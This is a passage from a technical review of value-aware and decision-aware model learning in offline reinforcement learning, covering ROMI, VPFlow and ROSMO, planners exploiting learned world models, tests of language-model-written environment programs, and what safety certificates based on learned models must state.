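ROSMO restrains the policy, whereas RAMBO trains the model to be pessimistic, using an adversarial term with weight $\lambda$ that lowers the policy's value. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this term contributes in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the estimated values hardly differed between weights of 0, 0.0003 (RAMBO's published weight) and 0.005, but they diverged to large negative numbers at 0.05 and 0.1.

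The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of nine D4RL datasets when the term's weight was 0.05, and on seven when it was 0.1. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this gradient pushes the model towards states where the value falls steeply. They tried no weights between 0.005 and 0.05, so a usable setting may exist in that range. But the three smallest weights gave almost the same scores, so adversarial training probably contributed little to RAMBO's published results. Short rollouts and the logged transitions mixed into training are more likely explanations.

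### ROMI's cautious value target

Qiao and colleagues propose a replacement called ROMI. For each logged transition, it looks at states within a distance $\xi$ of the observed next state $s'$ and takes the lowest value among them. The model should predict next states whose average value is close to this minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}V(\hat s)\;-\min_{\tilde s:\,d(\tilde s,s')\le\xi}V(\tilde s)\Big)^2\Big].$$

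With $\xi=0$, this is the ordinary value-aware loss with a single observed next state. A larger $\xi$ lowers the target. In practice, ROMI adds random noise to $s'$ ten times and uses the lowest of the ten values. Using 20 or 30 samples changed the average score on six datasets by less than one point.

Suppose the ditch is at position 0, the far side is at position 1, and the value rises evenly from 0 to 10 between them. With $\xi=0.1$, the target for landing on the far side is 9, and the target for landing in the ditch stays at 0. Under a model that met these targets, the bridge would be worth 6.1 and the jump 5.67. With $\xi=0.3$, the values would be 4.3 and 4.41, so the robot would jump.

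The result would be the same with 10,000 logged crossings and only ten logged jumps, provided that seven of the jumps succeeded, because the radius does not depend on how much data support a transition. In Uehara and Sun's algorithm, the set of plausible models shrinks as data accumulate, whereas ROMI's target protects against a displacement of a chosen size, regardless of how uncertain the data leave the model.

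### The Wasserstein argument

To justify the target, Qiao and colleagues start from the set of models whose Wasserstein distance from the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the data, is at most $\xi$. A fully pessimistic agent would use the model in this set that gives the lowest value. They state in Proposition 4.1 that this lowest value equals the value obtained by moving each predicted next state to the worst point within $\xi$ of it.

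The proposition is false as stated, because a limit on the average distance still allows a model to move a small amount of probability a long way. Suppose a robot lands 0.5 units from a cliff edge, and its position is worth 10 anywhere on the ground and 0 over the edge. With $\xi=0.1$, every point within the radius is on the ground, so ROMI's target is 10. But a model that gives the robot a 20% chance of landing just over the edge moves probability an average distance of $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. That model is in the set, and its average value is 8, which is lower than ROMI's target.

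The proof applies a single multiplier to the average distance, while a fixed radius requires a separate limit for every next state. Moving every next state by at most $\xi$ also satisfies the average limit, so the true worst case is never higher than ROMI's target and can be much lower. The two would be equal for a set of models in which no probability may move further than $\xi$. ROMI is therefore less pessimistic than the framework it was derived from, and its target doesn't account for dangers just outside the radius.

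ROMI also departs from that framework by averaging the error over logged actions instead of actions from the new policy. Qiao and colleagues chose this because forcing down the values of unlogged actions can make those values arbitrarily low. But if the robot's log contains only bridge crossings, the loss has no direct effect on the predicted value of a jump. That value falls only if the network generalizes the pessimism from crossings to jumps.

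### The bound on ROMI's value estimates

Proposition 4.2 addresses this generalization with two error terms, each a maximum over the simulated state-action pairs:

- $\epsilon_1$ is the largest gap between the model's average next-state value and the cautious target.
- $\epsilon_2$ is the largest gap between the true average next-state value and the cautious target.

The stated result is

$$Q-\frac{\gamma(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\hat Q\;\le\;Q+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_1}{1-\gamma},$$

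where $\hat Q$ is the learned Q-value and $Q$ the true one. The proof, however, calculates $Q$ with the maximum-likelihood model instead of the real environment. If that model overvalues an unlogged jump, the upper bound carries over the same mistake. With the two errors defined as above, the argument supports a bound for the real environment only if $\epsilon_2$ appears on the upper side too.

Even the stated bound allows overestimates, so it doesn't guarantee that $\hat Q$ is a valid lower estimate. A corollary limits $\epsilon_1$ to $L_V(\epsilon+\xi)$, where $L_V$ is the steepest slope of the value function and $\epsilon$ is the model's largest average prediction error during rollouts. In the robot's task, with a slope of 10, $\epsilon=0.01$, $\xi=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound permits an overestimate of 9.9, almost the whole range of values. This overestimate also grows with $\xi$,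 so the bound can't show that a larger radius makes the agent more cautious.

The experiments are better evidence on this point. Qiao and colleagues varied the radius $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. Larger radii clearly lowered the value estimates, and training stayed stable throughout.

### Restoring accurate dynamics

Like other value-aware losses, the cautious loss accepts impossible states that happen to have the right value. ROMI therefore trains the model by weighted maximum likelihood and uses the cautious loss only to set the weights:

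1. A weighting network gives each logged transition a weight between 0.5 and 2.
2. The model takes a gradient step that raises the weighted likelihood of the logged next states.
3. The weighting network changes so that a step like this would reduce the cautious loss further.

A transition gains weight if fitting it moves the model's predicted values towards their targets. The convergence proof for this procedure is weak because it requires learning rates of at least $c_2/\sqrt K$ and at most $c_1/K$ over $K$ steps, and for fixed constants no such rates exist once $K$ exceeds $(c_1/c_2)^2$.

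The limits on the weights also limit how pessimistic the model can be. If a model is flexible enough, training it with weighted likelihood makes each outcome's predicted probability proportional to its true probability times its weight. For the robot's jump, the most cautious weights are 0.5 for a success and 2 for a failure, which lower the predicted success rate from 0.7 to 0.37. The bridge has only one outcome, so no weighting can change the model's prediction for it.

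Most transitions in the simulated benchmarks resemble the bridge, because the simulators are deterministic. The weights would not affect a perfectly flexible model's predictions for these transitions, so the effect of $\xi$ presumably depends on limited capacity or incomplete training. The narrow range of weights may also explain why ROMI remained stable at $\xi=10$, since even an extremely low target cannot raise a weight above 2.

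### ROMI's benchmark results

Qiao and colleagues trained every method for one million steps. The table gives average scores over the datasets in each benchmark. Count-MORL penalizes state-action pairs that are rare in the data, and CQL is a pessimistic method that doesn't use a model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | RAMBO | MOBILE | Best other method | ROMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 77.3 (Count-MORL) | 79.5 |
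| NeoRL | 9 | 42.5 | 50.7 | 51.8 (CQL) | 52.5 |

ROMI outperformed RAMBO on 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets and tied on the other. Its D4RL average is close to MOBILE's average of 80 in Ni and colleagues' comparison. On NeoRL, it leads CQL by less than one point, with five runs per dataset.

For each D4RL and NeoRL dataset, Qiao and colleagues chose the radius $\xi$ from four values by the score it produced in the real environment. The chosen values raise doubts about how much of the improvement comes from pessimism. On all four Walker2d datasets in D4RL, the best setting was 0.01, the smallest they tried. If the value function is smooth, a radius this small leaves the target almost unchanged. Yet one of ROMI's largest gains over RAMBO was on Walker2d's medium-expert data, where it scored 113.3 and RAMBO scored 73.7. Value-aware weighting or other differences in training may account for that gain.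 A run with $\xi=0$ would help separate these explanations, but they do not report one.

### VPFlow: values from the log, actions near the log

*VPFlow* goes further than ROMI in dropping accurate dynamics and relies on the policy for restraint. Its tasks require an agent to reach a given goal, with a reward of −1 for every step before it arrives. If a logged trajectory reached the goal $d$ steps after some state, the value target for that state is

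$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=10$, this is about −9.6. Training rolls the model forward through up to 16 logged actions, and at each step the loss compares the value of the predicted latent state with the target for the state that actually followed. The loss has no term that compares the states themselves. As in ROSMO, the targets come from the logged behaviour, so they don't change when the policy improves.

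These targets have a weakness when outcomes are random, because training uses only goals that the trajectory went on to reach. If the goal is the far side of the gap, training leaves out the jumps that ended in the ditch, so jumping looks quick and certain. Even so, VPFlow succeeded 64% and 58% of the time in two mazes with random teleporters, more often than any baseline without a model.

The policy turns random noise into sequences of 16 actions. It is trained both to match the logged sequences and to produce ones with high predicted value. To choose actions, the planner searches over the noise, so every candidate plan is one the policy could have produced. The planner also scores states with the lower of two value estimates, which adds a little pessimism.

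On 17 datasets with state observations, the average success rate was 63%, compared with 33% for the best baseline. On 13 datasets with image observations, it was 38%, compared with 28%.

### Whether both parts are necessary

All three newer systems combine a value-based loss with something that limits the harm from errors the loss misses. ROSMO and VPFlow constrain the policy, while ROMI adds a likelihood loss and a cautious target. Their ablations test these additions separately.

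VPFlow provides the clearest evidence that restraining the planner helps. The table gives average success rates over all 30 datasets with the same trained model. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a sampling planner like the one in TD-MPC2.

| Planning method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 28.0% |
| CEM over actions | 10.0% |
| CEM over the policy's noise | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's own search over noise | 52.1% |

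Searching freely over actions did worse than not searching, while a similar search confined to the policy's noise improved on the policy. The planner settings were tuned for VPFlow's own search, which may have disadvantaged the action search, but the gap is large.

To test ROSMO's restraint, Liu and colleagues compared two reduced versions of the method on Ms. Pacman. The version that imitated good logged actions without the look-ahead target learned quickly and then levelled off. The version that used one-step look-ahead without imitation eventually overtook it, but fell short of the full method, especially with little data. Both versions kept the MuZero-style model losses, so this experiment doesn't show whether those losses need a dynamics loss alongside them.

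ROMI and VPFlow seem to disagree about whether a dynamics loss helps. When Qiao and colleagues trained ROMI's model directly on the cautious value loss, without weighted likelihood, its rollouts became less accurate and its scores fell on both datasets they tried. In *VPFlow*, training the model to predict latent states instead of values reduced success from 78% to 28% on one manipulation task, and from 79% to 0% on another with image observations.

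The model failed on images because the loss had no stop-gradient and the encoder collapsed to nearly the same representation for every observation. An extra loss against this collapse helped but didn't close the gap. Collapse cannot explain the result on the other task, where the model works with the simulator's state directly. But the comparison replaces one loss with the other, and the value function in the state-predicting version never trains on predicted states. It therefore doesn't test whether adding a dynamics loss would help, as latent consistency does in TD-MPC-style agents.

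The two systems also need different things from their models. ROMI's policy can move away from the logged data during rollouts, so its model must produce states from which it can make sensible further predictions. VPFlow trains its value function on the model's predicted states and then searches only near logged behaviour. A loss for dynamics accuracy and a restrained policy may therefore partly substitute for each other. Testing this would require training one system with both, with neither and with each alone, which none of these ablations does.

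Restraint does not remove model exploitation entirely. On some datasets, more rounds of VPFlow's search kept raising the predicted advantage while the real success rate peaked and then fell. The reported scores use the smallest number of rounds that gave the highest real success rate on each dataset. An agent with only logged data could not have determined that number.

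## Testing a model before a planner relies on it

The usual test of a learned model measures how well it predicts held-back data. But those data come from the same behaviour policy as the training data, so they provide little evidence of the model's accuracy where a planner may go. Suppose one in a thousand of the robot's logged actions is a jump, and the model gives jumps a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.7. The model's error in total-variation distance is 0.2 on a jump but only 0.0002 averaged over the log. The model's estimate of the value of always jumping is 1.8 points too high.

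### A model without a wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures how badly such a test can fail. In its experiments, a large language model writes a program that models the environment, using a description of the rules and a sample of recorded transitions. The program passes the test if it reproduces every sampled transition to within $10^{-9}$.

In the main experiment, a cart starts near position 0 and accelerates left or right for 80 steps. The reward is about 0.3 per step left of position −6 and about 1 per step right of position 12, but a wall at position 8 stops the cart from reaching the larger reward. The description leaves out the wall, and the sample comes from 40 runs with random actions, which rarely reach it. If no run touches the wall, a program without a wall reproduces the whole sample.

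The planner draws random action sequences, scores them with the program, takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. When the program leaves out the wall, the planner drives to the right, towards the larger reward, hits the wall and keeps pushing against it until the episode ends. It earns 0.02 on average. The same planner with the true dynamics goes left and earns 17.77.

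If a random run touches the wall with probability $r$, then $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. Aguilar Martín defines the danger of the procedure as the expected loss from the programs it accepts. For a fixed program without the wall, this is

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N.$$

The play cost is the return the planner loses by using the program, divided by the gap in return between planning with the true dynamics and acting at random.

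| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return with the wall-less program | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The planner does badly at every wall position, so the danger depends almost entirely on whether the check finds the wall. The check needs about 260 random runs to have a 95% chance of finding a wall at 8, and about 1,250 for a wall at 10.

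Aguilar Martín then had two GPT-5.4 models write the programs. With the wall at 8, half of the 40 independent samples contained no contact with it. All 20 of those samples led to a program that passed the check and left the planner pinned against the wall.

A stricter tolerance would not help, because the program is exact everywhere except at the wall, where its error is 4.2. A different loss would not help either, because if the sample contains no contact with the wall, no score based only on predictions at the sampled inputs can distinguish a program with the wall from one without it. This limit applies to the one-step value-aware loss with any fixed value target. The check also always rejected a program that doubled the cart's drag, although the planner lost nothing by using it.

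When the sample did include contacts, the language models wrote the correct rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and a similar pendulum task. But they failed in all 156 attempts when the obstacle was a circular or square patch in a plane. A simple least-squares fit located the circle in 12 of 20 samples with a circular patch, so the language models failed on those 12 even though the data were sufficient.

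### Checking where the planner looks

A second random sample catches only some of the faulty programs. Of 650 programs that passed on the sample used to write them, 40 failed on an independent sample of the same size. When the wall is at 8, two samples of 40 runs both miss it 40% of the time.

Aguilar Martín therefore recommends changing the test distribution, not the loss. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, planning with the program instead of the true dynamics changes the planner's return by at most the probability that the planner queries the program somewhere the program is wrong. This includes queries at states in imagined plans, which the cart may never reach.

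*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that one well-chosen test game can expose an error that random games miss. In a small game with hidden information, a program inferred the hidden state incorrectly. It passed all 8,156 comparisons from 2,000 random games, yet a planner using it lost every game. Replacing one random game with a game played by a trusted planner produced four mismatches, enough to reject the program. The game was built to demonstrate this failure, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

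A trusted planner would not have exposed the missing wall, however. With the true dynamics, the planner went left and never touched the wall in 20 episodes. With the wall-less program, it hit the wall in every episode. The test therefore has to follow the planner as it uses the model under test, and the planner has to be the one that will be deployed. The cross-entropy method lost almost nothing with the same program because its simulated plans crossed the wall less often, but a search that misses false rewards can also miss real ones.

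Such a test needs the true outcomes of the planner's actions. On the cart, observing them means a collision, so the test requires a trusted simulator for dangerous tasks. Searching for the policy with the largest value error, as Dann and colleagues do, covers more policies but has the same requirement.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on three published models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. These models encode images as latent states and predict how actions change those states. The planner searches for actions that minimize the predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the encoding of a goal image.

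In the main experiments, the cross-entropy method runs for 30 iterations. In each one, it draws 300 action sequences and fits its distribution to the best 30. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration. On Wall, where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 iterations. It fell to 39% after 30 iterations and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

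A plan is called adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems on which its final plan fails, out of those it solved at some iteration. The rate leaves out problems that no iteration solved, so it is not the overall failure rate. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

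The decline occurs because the planner selects candidates by their predicted cost. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. The model's errors came largely from faulty data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. As a result, the model underestimated movement and the planner chose actions that were too large, yet the model's validation loss looked normal. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

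Tian and colleagues could not tell from the model's predictions alone which plans would fail. They tested each score by how often it ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task of moving a cube with a robot arm. No other score they tried exceeded 0.63, including measures of how unusual the predicted states or planned actions were.

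### The round-trip check

Their remedy checks whether the predicted states are consistent with the planned actions:

1. Train a small network on logged data to take two consecutive latent states and predict the sum of the actions between them.
2. Use the model to predict the states for each candidate plan.
3. Apply the network to each pair of consecutive predicted states, and compare the result with the sum of the planned actions.
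4. Add the average squared difference, multiplied by a weight, to the plan's predicted cost. The planner ranks candidates by this new total.

The network predicts a sum of actions because these models predict only one state for every five actions, and many different action sequences connect the same two states. In TwoRoom, another navigation task, the network explained 96% of the variance in the sums, while a network that predicted individual actions did no better than predicting their mean.

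Suppose one plan has a predicted cost of 0.1, but its actions sum to 8 while its predicted movement corresponds to a sum of 4. The squared difference is 16. Another plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a squared difference of 1. Adding 0.02 times the squared difference to each predicted cost gives totals of 0.42 and 0.32, so the planner now prefers the second plan.

The check only has to change the ranking. Tian and colleagues measure how often the planner succeeds and don't report a detection rate for individual plans. The table gives results without replanning for the seven combinations with high adversarial rates. MPPI is another planner that samples action sequences, and Reacher is a task with a two-joint arm.

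| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
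| JEPA-WM, Wall | cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

On Wall with DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, the check reduced the adversarial rate to 10%. A penalty on disagreement among five models reached only 61% success on the same task. Replanning already corrects many bad plans, so when the planner replanned, the check raised success by only one percentage point on Wall, but by 11 on Cube. The check brought no significant gain for planners with low adversarial rates, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems.

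The check would not have found the cart's missing wall, because the program without the wall predicts free motion, and a network trained on free motion would recover the planned actions correctly.

### Applying the check to decision-aware models

The three models learn to predict encoded observations without a value function, so they are not decision-aware. But executing the plan after each iteration would work just as well with a decision-aware model, because this check only compares predicted results with actual ones.

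The round-trip check depends on what the latent states contain. In the example with states $x$ and $y$, the swapped model predicts $y$ after action $a$. If the encoder distinguishes the two states and the log includes both actions, the network infers action $b$ from the predicted state, and the mismatch with $a$ exposes the error. If the encoder merges $x$ and $y$ because they have the same value, the network cannot tell which action led to the predicted state.

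MuZero's predicted latent states can also drift from the encodings of real observations, so a network trained on real encodings might penalize good plans. The check should be better suited to models trained with a latent consistency loss, such as TD-MPC2, but Tian and colleagues did not test it on such a model.

### What a safety certificate must state

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety proofs with three components: a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with cautious overestimates where feasible. It must also represent its own uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies, and allow monitoring while the system runs.

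Suppose a proof shows that the model meets a specification over $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. Then the real system meets the specification with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

The error rate depends on the policy. With the wall at 8, random actions make the cart touch it in 1.1% of 80-step runs, which corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00014. Using that figure for the planner would promise a 98.9% chance of avoiding the wall, when in fact the planner hits it every time. A certificate based on a learned model should therefore state:

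- which policies it covers, including how far a planner may depart from them;
- how many steps it covers;
- the error bound, and whether it applies to transitions, rewards or a safety cost;
- how much data support the bound, and which policy collected them.

A bound on the transition error for every state and action would cover all policies, but only up to the safe horizon.

Later work checks the proof separately from the accuracy of the model. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a proof checker confirms that conclusions follow from learned rules, while interaction with the environment tests the rules themselves. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 134 of 135 generated game models passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models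 with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still "challenging to construct".

### Why a certificate lapses when the policy improves

Suppose a self-driving car must keep clear of a pedestrian. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set a safety radius from 100 recorded runs. It measures how far the pedestrian strayed from the predicted path in each run and uses the 91st smallest distance as the radius. In a new run under the same driving policy, the pedestrian stays within that radius of the predicted path with probability at least 90%.

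If the car uses this result to plan a faster route, the pedestrian may react differently, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee by adding a margin to the radius, proportional to the change in the car's controls. If the radius is 1.2 metres, the controls change by at most 0.4 units, and each unit can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres, the new radius is 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 metres. The car then collects new runs and recalibrates. This method requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. No such limit exists for the cart, because its velocity drops abruptly to zero at the wall.

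*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead limits how much each update can change the policy. An update may multiply an action's probability by a factor between $2-C$ and $C$, where $C$ is between 1 and 2. With $C=1.5$, an action with a probability of 1% needs at least ten updates to reach 50%, and the agent collects new data along the way. If the model's losses on current data are small, improvements in the model carry over to the environment up to a bounded error. The agent still has to try the unfamiliar action, but less often at first.

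### Accurate rewards, inaccurate safety costs

A decision-aware model can predict rewards perfectly for every policy and still be wrong about safety. Suppose action $a$ takes a robot through an empty corridor, and action $b$ takes it through one with a 20% chance of hitting a person. Both routes are equally long and earn 10 points, whether or not the robot hits anyone. A model that swaps the two corridors' collision risks still has the correct reward value for every policy, so a value-aware loss based on rewards is zero.

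If the specification allows at most a 1% chance of collision, a verifier using this model rejects $a$ and approves $b$, so the safety check steers the robot into the person's path.

A separate value function can give the expected number of collisions from each state. It is 0 for the empty corridor and 0.2 for the occupied one. When it is added as a value target, the swapped model has a squared error of 0.04 on each action. If the log records collisions in both corridors, refitting can correct the model. This error may need extra weight in the loss because it is small compared with errors in a 10-point reward. If the log has no record of collisions, the agent needs new collision data or a cautious assumption about collisions.

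Some specifications cannot be reduced to one extra value function. Dalrymple and colleagues include rules about the order of events and about what would have happened otherwise, which reward functions typically cannot express. They also require the model to describe the world in enough detail to state the specification. A latent state trained only to predict rewards, values and policies may not record where people are, so a verifier could not check a rule about keeping a safe distance from them.
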